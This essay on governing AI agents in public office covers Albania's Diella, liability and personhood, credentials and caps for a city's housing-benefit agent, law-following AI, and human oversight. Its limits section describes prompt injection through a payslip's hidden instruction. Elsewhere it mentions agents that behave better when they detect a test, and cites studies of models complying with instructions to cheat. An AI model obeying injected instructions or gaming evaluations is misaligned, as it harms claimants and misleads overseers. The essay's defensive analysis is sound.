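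Critics objected that the constitution does not allow such a minister. Article 100 requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, able to deliberate, vote and bear responsibility, according to Vox News' *DW*, a reprint of a report by the German broadcaster. In the same report, the lawyer Sokol Hazizaj argued that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way that no algorithm can be. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, opposition politicians ask whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

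Rama answers in the same article that the government is delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. This fits the original plan only if signing at the end counts as making the final decision. An official who signs without having taken part in the evaluation has the legal power to decide but can hardly use it.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that were not in the constitution or any law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

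The majority never ruled on the merits, as 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains. The passages were addressed only to the prime minister and set no general rules, so the court could not review them as it reviews legislation. The applicants, a fifth of the members of parliament, also could not bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had identified no power of their own that the decrees had infringed.

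The court did describe Diella as an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, used to process data faster in public tenders. Since Diella is not a person, the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it, according to a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). This reasoning lets the government keep calling Diella a minister because Diella does not legally hold the office. Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented, arguing that the court should have examined the merits. They thought presenting Diella as a minister is more than a matter of image, since the office requires a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility.

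Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the judgment's conditions for using AI in public office, which are the part useful to other governments. An AI system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Its use needs a clear and foreseeable legal framework, especially where the results affect people's rights. Institutions must supervise the system, protect personal data, prevent discrimination, and be able to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data. The body or official to whom the law gave the power always remains responsible.

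These conditions resemble the Carltona principle but are stricter about not treating the machine as an official. It is unclear how strongly they bind future governments, because the court stated them in a case it dismissed without deciding the merits. The court also found that the decrees are not a sufficient basis for new powers. Albania would need a law authorising Diella to decide tenders, and on the court's reasoning that law would still have to leave a body made up of people responsible.

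### What Diella does in procurement

About a year after the appointment, Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development". Its managers had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, according to the Uruguayan newspaper El País.

Accounts of the timetable differ. According to the 7 October 2026 headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026), Economy Minister Delina Ibrahimaj promised that procurement would start using AI "within autumn". In the government's account, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* (2026), she is aiming for the autumn of the following year. The page is undated, but if it describes the same period, the target is autumn 2027. The later date fits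 Kashta's description of the project better.

In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer had to collect their own papers, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports his promise that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. That would be a safeguard, and a retreat from the idea of tenders without human involvement. But the same month he told an audience in Paris that the aim was procurement entirely by AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026).

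None of these accounts describes a tender that Diella has evaluated or decided. As of mid-November 2026, its documented work is helping people on e-Albania, and its role in procurement is still a plan. Diella's record therefore can't yet show whether AI makes tenders less corrupt.

### The case against the heads of AKSHI

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors allege that senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him, to make him drop his appeals against AKSHI tenders. A court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting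 Project, prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies by mid-August 2026. None had been indicted, and the investigation was still open.

The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. In June an appeal court released some of them but kept the former director's assets frozen, as Java News' *Apeli i GJKKO ndryshon pjesërisht vendimin për sekuestrimet e pasurive* (2026) reports. The allegations remain unproven in court. The suspect tenders do not include the development of Diella, and nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella to commit an offence.

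In parliament, the government played a speech in which the avatar, Diella, claimed to have no relatives to favour and no friends to reward. The people who choose its data and instructions have both, even if the software does not. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned in El País that AI in a system without integrity may become a black box that centralises power. A better arrangement would require a body outside AKSHI to approve each change to Diella's instructions and let auditors inspect the record of changes.

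### Who pays for an agent's error

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

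In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded damages of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

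The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot in that case only gave information. But the ruling's reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent that can take money or sign contracts. The organisation chose the agent, can test it and profits from it, while the customer can do little to prevent an error.

Public offices may escape this kind of claim. In the late 1980s, the English Court of Appeal held in *Jones v Department of Employment* that a man wrongly refused unemployment benefit could not sue the deciding officer in negligence, because Parliament had given him a right of appeal instead. An appeal might get a tenant her unpaid benefit, but it would not compensate her if she were evicted in the meantime. A city that introduces an agent can promise in advance to pay for such losses.

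The city should also budget for errors in the tenant's favour. Suppose the agent wrongly grants 1% of its 14,000 monthly claims, at an average of €300 a month, and the office takes three months to notice. Each month's claims then cost the city 140 × €300 × 3, or €126,000. The city may be able to recover some of this from the developer if the contract says so, but developers often limit their liability, so the city should negotiate this before it signs. Tenants should not have to wait while the city and the developer argue over fault.

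### Legal personhood for agents

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, so it can own property and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so the status doesn't require a mind. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not be legal persons.

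Supporters start from cases in which nobody seems to be at fault, such as when the developer tested the agent properly, the deployer followed the instructions, and the agent still caused harm that neither could have foreseen. If the agent had its own assets or insurance, the victim could claim against it directly. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They think highly capable AI systems with aims of their own would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could make contracts, own property and go to court, because they would then have something to lose by fighting.

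Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant reply in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that personhood could shield the people behind the machine from liability. A firm could give risky work to an agent that owned almost nothing and let the victims sue the agent. Owners can use companies in the same way, but a company has directors whom a court can disqualify and shareholders who lose money when it pays damages. An AI agent has no directors or shareholders unless the law adds them, and then the law might as well hold those people liable directly. Compulsory insurance for deployers would also cover accidents that are nobody's fault and, like car insurance, would not require making the machine a legal person.

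Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AI systems having lasting aims and responding to incentives, and it faces the conflict of interest that Kolt describes. Whatever its merits for future systems, it gives the city no reason to make its benefit agent a legal person, because tenants need someone who can lose office or money over a wrong decision.

At least three US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI in 2024. All three laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. They prevent a deployer in those states from arguing that its agent is the proper defendant, but they do not determine which human or company must pay. AI may still be able to gain much of what personhood offers through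 company law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law could let software control a limited liability company with no human members, though other scholars dispute this reading.

### The appointment document

The city should define the agent's role in a written appointment that the council adopts before the first payment. The table shows what the appointment must specify.

| Matter to settle | Entry for the housing-benefit agent | What can happen without it |
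|---|---|---|
| Legal source | The provision that permits automated grants, and the regulation that fixes who qualifies | A court sets aside thousands of grants |
| Decisions covered | Grants of clear claims only; refusals, reductions and the recovery of overpayments stay with caseworkers | The role grows each time someone adds a tool |
| Status of the decision | Each grant is the city's decision from the moment the letter goes out | The city disowns a letter on which a tenant relied, as in Pintarich |
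| Responsible official | The head of the benefit office, by name, with a named deputy | The council has nobody to question |
| Control of instructions | Who may change the agent's goal, rules or model; someone outside the office must approve each change | A mayor quietly moves some districts to the front |
| Cost of errors | The city corrects the mistake and pays first, then claims from the developer | Tenants wait for the end of a contract dispute |
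| Duration | Twelve months, after which the appointment lapses unless the council renews it | A trial becomes permanent by default |

The responsible official cannot check every decision. Even if she spent all 160 of her working hours in a month on checking, she would have only 41 seconds for each of the 14,000 grants. She is therefore responsible for the arrangement as a whole: whether the agent was fit for the work, whether someone examined a proper sample of its decisions, and whether she acted when errors rose.

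Naming an official can also produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system she had little control over. To avoid this, the document must give the official the power to suspend the agent without asking the mayor, access to all its records, and enough staff to examine them. It should also require a record of any warning she gives and the reply she receives, so that responsibility passes to whoever overrules her.

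The council should publish the document, apart from details that would help fraudsters, and each decision letter should refer to it. The official should sign it before the launch and be free to refuse. If no senior official will sign, the agent should not start work.

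## Limiting what the agent can do and settling what it must refuse

Engineers have to turn the council's appointment document into technical limits on the agent, because the document alone does not constrain software. An agent that holds the city's banking password can empty the account even if the council has forbidden it. The limits have to hold even when the agent misreads an instruction or a fraudster tricks it. Some unlawful orders will still fall within the limits, and the agent has to refuse those itself.

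### Limits outside the agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It also advises organisations to block a tool altogether rather than tell the agent not to use it. Suppose an applicant uploads a payslip containing a hidden instruction to award the maximum. This is called prompt injection, and it can work even on an agent told to ignore such instructions, because the model receives both the warning and the hidden instruction as text. If the payment system rejects every award above a fixed amount, the applicant can gain at most that amount.

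The benefit agent needs only the tools to read files, look up rents, record a grant and order a payment. Without a web browser it cannot search an applicant's social media. Agents with open-ended jobs are harder to restrict, because nobody knows in advance what they will need. A draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists this problem among its open questions.

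The office needs to cap both the size of each award and the total the agent can grant in a day. The agent grants about 667 claims each working day, at an average of €300 a month, so each day's awards add about €200,000 to the city's monthly spending. A cap of €900 a month per award prevents a single excessive payment, but an agent that malfunctioned overnight could still make 10,000 awards of €900, worth €9 million a month. A daily cap of €250,000 in new monthly spending would limit such a failure and leave room for busy days.

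Even a daily cap can fail if several copies of the agent run at once. Two copies might each see that €1,000 remains and each award €800. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the money before issuing a credential for that one transaction. The second copy would then find only €200 left and be unable to award €800.

A caseworker should sign any grant above a certain amount. If one grant in twenty exceeds €600, a threshold at that level requires about 33 signatures a day. A threshold of €300 might require more than 300 signatures, and caseworkers would soon approve grants by reflex. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, compares this to an attack in which thieves send someone login requests until she approves one without thinking. Fraudsters who learn the threshold will claim €590, so auditors should look for awards bunched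 just below it.

Permissions should also expire automatically. According to the NIST post, developers often give agents permanent keys because this is the fastest way to get them working, then leave the keys in configuration files and logs where others can find them. If the office issues a new key every morning and the old one expires, a thief who finds last week's key cannot use it.

The log should record what the agent read, which version of the rules it applied, what it did, and who last changed its instructions. It must also resist tampering by the office itself. One method is to include a digital fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, so that an old entry no longer matches its fingerprint if someone changes it. If the office sends the latest fingerprint to the city's auditor every evening, nobody can rewrite the whole log without being detectable.

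IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, combined such limits. Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and reviewers audit a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is the company's own account, which reports savings but no error rates. A benefit office should expect a smaller share of harmless cases, since a missed rent payment is harder to recover from than a failed password reset.

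### How an agent credential works

The bank that receives the agent's payment orders has to know that they are genuine. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an outside party must be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. An agent credential is the digital record that makes these checks possible. The paper notes that the method can be similar to the one people already use to let an application read their calendar.

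For the benefit agent, it could work like this:

1. The city establishes its own identity with the bank, and the head of the benefit office proves hers with her staff login.
2. The office gives the agent its own pair of keys. The private key, which stays secret, produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key.
3. The head of the office signs a delegation that names the city, the agent's public key, the permitted actions, the caps and the expiry time. If anyone alters a word, the signature no longer matches.
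4. The agent sends the delegation to the bank with a payment order signed with its private key. A thief who had copied only the delegation could not produce that second signature.
5. The bank checks both signatures, compares the order with the permitted actions and caps, and looks in a register to see whether the city has withdrawn the delegation.
6. The bank then pays or rejects the order and keeps a receipt. If something goes wrong, the city revokes the delegation in the register, and the bank rejects the next order.

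The delegation in step 3 might contain the following.

| Field | Entry for the housing-benefit agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The city, through its benefit office | The bank knows whose money it is |
| Responsible official | The head of the benefit office, by name | Someone answers for the delegation |
| Agent | Its public key, model version and version of instructions | A changed agent needs a new delegation |
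| Permitted actions | Read files, grant clear claims, order payment | Refusals and reductions stay with caseworkers |
| Forbidden actions | Change an applicant's bank details, pass authority to another agent | Both are easy routes to fraud |
| Cap per award | €900 a month; a caseworker signs above €600 | Limits the cost of a single mistake |
| Cap per day | €250,000 in new monthly awards | Limits the cost of many mistakes |
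| Validity | 7:00 to 19:00 on one working day | A stolen delegation soon becomes useless |
| Revocation | By the head of the office, her deputy or the city's auditor | Nobody has to wait for the mayor |

The credential proves that the agent had authority to make a payment, but not that the payment was right. The bank can see that the €640 payment is below the cap and carries a caseworker's signature, but it cannot tell whether the tenant exists.

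*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats credentials as part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agents, comparable to HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. These systems would attribute actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harmful actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is less mature. For example, if the bank noticed 40 new tenants sharing one account number, it would probably have to phone the city.

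### Where the standards stand

According to the NIST post, many people give agents their own passwords instead of separate credentials. The records then show every action as the person's, so nobody can tell which ones the agent took.

NIST published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in early February 2026 and launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST had also asked for views on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that companies such as Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson favour unique, verifiable identities for agents, narrow authority, and revocation at machine speed. The respondents see NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation for agents.

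The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), shows that the centre had released a summary of the responses by mid-November 2026 and was still inviting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) The centre had not yet decided what form the project would take, so deployers can't yet claim to follow a NIST standard for agents.

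Booth and colleagues also limit the first stage to agents inside organisations, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. A benefit office needs help with outside agents too, because tenants will send their own to ask questions and file appeals.

Singapore's IMDA has more detailed guidance, a framework it launched in January 2026 and updated to version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity in a central register, and that its authority be time-limited and non-transferable. Users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than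 they have. IMDA acknowledges that present identity systems do not work well for agents that serve several people with different permissions or that start other agents.

A public office should go beyond this guidance in two respects. IMDA lets an organisation link an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, but a council cannot question a supervising agent, so the city should always name an official. The rule about the user's own permissions also does not account for speed. A caseworker with authority to grant claims might grant 30 a day, while an agent with the same authority could grant thousands. The daily cap therefore has to limit the damage, as the caseworker's slower pace used to.

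### The risk of surveillance

Victims of harmful agents have good reason to want agents identified. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a romance scam in which one agent talks to hundreds of people. Each victim sees only an invented persona and has no direct way to find the operator.

But if every agent had to reveal its owner, websites could record what each person's agent read, and a government could demand the records. Tenants might stop asking an agent about their rights if their landlord or the benefit office could see the question. Whoever issues the credentials could refuse them to opponents or price out small developers, and online platforms already have commercial reasons to exclude other companies' agents. The scammer might still use a stolen credential or pretend to be human.

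With selective disclosure, a tenant's agent could use a credential to prove that it acts for a resident of the city without revealing which one. The issuer makes a fingerprint of each fact in the credential, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess the fact from the fingerprint, and signs the list of fingerprints. The owner reveals only the facts that a website needs, and the website checks them against the signed list. Websites could still recognise the agent if it showed the same signed list everywhere, so the issuer should supply many single-use credentials.

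To help victims, the issuer could keep the owner's name and reveal it only on a court order. This keeps websites from learning who the owner is, but it makes the issuer an attractive target for hackers and governments. Splitting the record between two bodies, so that neither can identify anyone alone, would reduce that risk but slow investigations.

The objection is strong against requiring every agent to identify itself, but much weaker against requiring this of agents that act for public bodies and companies, which have no private life to protect. The benefit office's agent should always say whom it acts for. A tenant's agent should be able to ask general questions without a credential. When it files an appeal, it should have to prove only that the tenant authorised it.

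### Orders that pass every check

The mayor's order to put closely contested districts first would pass all these checks, because the credential is valid, the agent has permission to arrange its queue, and the total stays below the cap. External limits control which actions an agent can take, but they rarely detect an unlawful purpose.

The mayor used to need the caseworkers' cooperation for such an order. Every leader depends on officials in this way, because a ruler cannot personally arrest opponents, read their letters or stop their benefits. Officials can refuse such orders, delay them or tell a journalist. They might do so out of conscience, fear of prosecution or fear that colleagues will despise them. A leader who expects refusal may never give the order. Agents that obey every order remove this restraint, and one person may then be able to do what used to take thousands. *Law-Following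 AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls such agents "AI henchmen" and argues that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny.

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals had shown the public what Nixon was doing, and the outcry forced him to accept a new prosecutor. He resigned the following August. An agent that quietly declined an order would achieve much less than those two officials, because nobody else would hear about it.

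Human staff may be a less reliable safeguard than claimed, because officials often obey. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years, although government lawyers had warned before it began that it would need new legislation. Replacing staff with AI agents could still do harm, because even a small chance that someone will refuse or disclose the plan can deter a leader who needs hundreds of people to carry it out.

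### Agents designed to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, meaning agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law, even when ordered to. They want this above all in high-stakes settings such as government. Holding the principal liable afterwards works poorly in government because immunity rules often protect the state and its officials.

O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into code, as earlier scholars mostly imagined they would, because current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the relevant law, notice when it changes, and consult lawyers in hard cases.

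Under the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on agents and require developers to design agents that fulfil them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the central innovation as giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights. These duties would be useful as a standard even though an agent cannot suffer a penalty, because an auditor could find that an agent had broken the law without first proving what any human intended. The city would still have to answer for the breach.

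**Which laws count.** O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to comply with a broad set of laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law, but not with every rule. In *Law-Following AI 1*, which first set out the idea, O'Keefe had already called following all laws hard and unnecessary. An agent that stopped for every possible breach of any bylaw would finish little work. For the benefit agent, a sensible list would include the benefit rules, equality and data protection law, election law, and the criminal law on fraud and misuse of office. The council should adopt the list in public, because the list determines which orders the agent will refuse.

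**When the law is unclear.** The agent should carry out clearly lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. If it is unsure whether an order is lawful, it should pause that order, send the question to a person, and continue with other work. For instance, an order to prioritise districts with many evictions may have a good reason even if those districts are also closely contested in elections.

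The person who gives an agent an order should not decide whether that order is lawful. In English councils, an official called the monitoring officer must report to the council if a proposal would break the law, and the council cannot carry out the proposal until it has considered the report. If an agent flags an order as possibly unlawful, the flag could go to such an officer, with a copy to the auditor, and a court could settle any remaining dispute.

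This office would mostly receive false alarms. Suppose officials give the agent 2,000 orders a month, two of them unlawful. If the agent catches nine in ten unlawful orders and wrongly stops one in a hundred lawful ones, it will stop about 22 orders a month, and 20 of those will be lawful. The monitoring officer can easily read 22 orders, but she may grow used to releasing them, so the auditor should recheck the ones she releases.

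### Asking institutions instead of holding fixed values

A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that no list of laws or values can be enough. Instructions to an agent always leave something out. Among humans, norms and laws fill the gaps, but these are also ambiguous and incomplete. Societies therefore have institutions, such as courts and legislatures, to settle which behaviour counts as wrong. The paper calls these classification institutions.

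In the paper's theory of social order, people mostly avoid behaviour that others punish, including through criticism and refusing to do business as well as fines. A stable order needs ordinary people to punish the same things, which they can do if they look to a shared institution. Agents that take over people's daily dealings would also have to take over this enforcement. They would need normative competence, which the paper defines as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. New institutions would let agents look up authoritative judgements quickly enough to act on them.

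In one of its examples, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The law may well leave a private company free to choose its suppliers, so an agent that checked only for illegality could comply, while one that understood democratic norms would recognise that a politician was punishing an opponent.

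The paper overstates how much its proposal differs from law-following AI. It groups law-following AI with approaches that encode values as fixed settings, but the agents O'Keefe and colleagues describe would look up the law as it changes and ask lawyers. Under both proposals, the agent would take hard questions to an outside authority. The proposals differ on what the agent does when no law applies.

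Normative competence has a serious weakness where power is already concentrated. If a president's supporters punish every company that employs his critics, an agent that predicts punishment and adjusts to it will avoid the critics. To prevent this, the paper appeals to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded observer who judges conduct by whether it deserves blame, not by whether anyone will blame it. But an agent would then need to distinguish fair sanctions from unfair ones, and people disagree about which sanctions are fair.

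The paper also proposes that agents help punish businesses that break the law, for example by refusing to trade with them. If there were rumours about a supplier's taxes, a few human buyers avoiding it would do limited harm, but thousands of agents built on the same model might all drop it within an hour, before any court had heard the case. For now, a public office should use law to decide what its agent must refuse and send questions about wider norms to people, because the institutions that would answer agents' questions directly are still a research proposal.

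### Objections to a machine that refuses

**An agent's refusal could override an elected government.** Voters may elect a council to change how the benefit office works, and an agent that misread the law could block the change. If trained staff remain, the council can have a caseworker carry out the order and answer for it. If the agent has replaced all the staff, its refusal amounts to a veto. An agent should therefore only decline and report, and never sabotage an order, deceive officials or act against them on its own initiative. Once a court has ruled that an order is lawful, the agent should follow it.

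The delay does more harm in an emergency. After a flood, a council may want to pay 3,000 households without the usual documents, and waiting two days for a legal opinion could leave families without shelter. The city can adopt emergency rules in advance, with their own caps and expiry dates, so that the agent has a lawful instruction to follow.

**The company that trains the model would influence how the agent interprets the law.** Its staff influence how the model applies terms such as "discrimination" or "public order". If hundreds of offices use the same model, one company's interpretation could spread across the country. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that aligning agents with law is more legitimate than aligning them with values. That is persuasive about where the rules come from, since elected legislatures write them, but the developer still influences how the agent interprets them.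 A city can reduce this influence by testing the agent on its own list of cases, publishing the results, and requiring notice before the developer changes the model.

An agent that always followed the law would enforce bad laws, such as those requiring segregation in the American South in 1950. It would also offer little protection from a government that controlled the legislature. In April 1933 the new Nazi regime used a law to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents from the civil service, and an agent that checked only legality would have processed the dismissals.

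Agents can be required to refuse unlawful orders without being required to enforce every law. A city could therefore reserve some lawful but grave actions, such as removing a child from a family, for human officials, who would still be able to resist. For other actions, a leader who wanted agents to do something unlawful would at least have to change the law first, in public, where opponents can vote, sue and organise. This would constrain a mayor without a council majority but do little to stop a dictator.

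These disputes are far from settled. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas without claiming a consensus.

### Whether current models refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before governments entrust an agent with public power, they should verify that it obeys the law even when someone instructs it to break it. There is little public evidence on whether agents do this, and the more careful studies used models that developers have since replaced.

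*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models as agents in tasks where cheating paid, such as reporting the result of a die roll. When told outright to cheat, the models complied far more often than the people. An explicit ban on cheating in that task reduced the models' compliance more than a general appeal to ethics did. The experiment supports the obedient-bureaucracy argument, although the stakes were small and no one gave orders with the authority of an employer.

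*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) tested agents on 110 plainly malicious tasks, such as obtaining a forged passport. One leading model refused about 85% of them, another about half, and a third about 1%. An unlawful order from a superior is harder to recognise than these tasks because it usually looks like ordinary work.

A more recent figure is much less reliable. The notes to the podcast episode *No Identity, No Accountability* (Autonomous Signal, 2026) mention research in which leading agents broke EU law in up to 93% of test scenarios, but do not identify the study. Even if the figure is right, an agent that breaks a law while pursuing a lawful goal might still refuse an openly unlawful order.

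The city should therefore run its own test before the launch and after every change of model. It could write 100 unlawful instructions and 100 similar lawful ones, and give some of the unlawful ones a cover story, such as "the legal department has approved this". Lawyers who did not write the instructions should mark the answers. Even if the agent refuses all 100 unlawful instructions, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, by a statistical rule of thumb. The agent might also detect the test and behave better than it would in real use.

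A clever mayor would also avoid giving an order that looks unlawful. An aide could ask the agent to start with a list of postcodes "for operational reasons", and the agent could not know that someone had picked them from a map of marginal districts. The log would still contain evidence of the favouritism. If the auditor compares waiting times every week and finds four days in marginal districts and nine elsewhere, she can ask who supplied the list.

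## Arranging human oversight that catches errors

An auditor who compares waiting times each week can detect favouritism, but only after it has delayed some households. Other forms of human oversight let someone step in earlier but take more staff time. The office has to choose among them because it rarely has enough staff time to do them all well.

### Four forms of oversight

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, intervene while the agent works, review a sample of finished work, or set constraints before the work begins. Policy documents often use different terms, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. A person is "in the loop" if she approves each decision, "on the loop" if she monitors the system and handles exceptions, and "over the loop" if she sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

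| Form | What it does well | How it fails | Use in the benefit office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Stops an error before it does harm | Reviewers approve by reflex when most requests are fine | Refusals, reductions and grants above €600 |
| Intervention during the work | Stops a fault that is spreading from file to file | The person watching loses attention, or the agent finishes first | An alarm that halts payments when a day's awards look unusual |
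| Review of samples | Measures how often the agent is wrong | Comes after the decision, and leaves most errors in place | A random selection of files every month |
| Constraints fixed in advance | Apply to every file without using anyone's attention | Miss the cases that nobody foresaw | Caps, forbidden actions and rules for passing a file to a caseworker |

Organisations still supervise most agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

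The amount of review an agent needs can be hard to guess from its accuracy. The same paper cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. In an office with 20,000 files a month, people would review 7,840 files with the first system and 5,920 with the second. An office choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each one needs, as well as how often each is right.

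### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

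- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a division of labour in which the provider makes oversight possible and the deployer organises it.

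These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

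Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An office could train its staff, install a stop button and still approve nearly every wrong decision, so it needs evidence of which errors its reviewers notice.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Ben Green raised this problem before today's agents existed, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected. He argued that the policies also did harm, because the promise of a human check made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame. Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works and to submit that evidence to public review. Most of the research he drew on concerned tools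 that gave an official a score or a recommendation, and reviewers have far more to check when they oversee an agent.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

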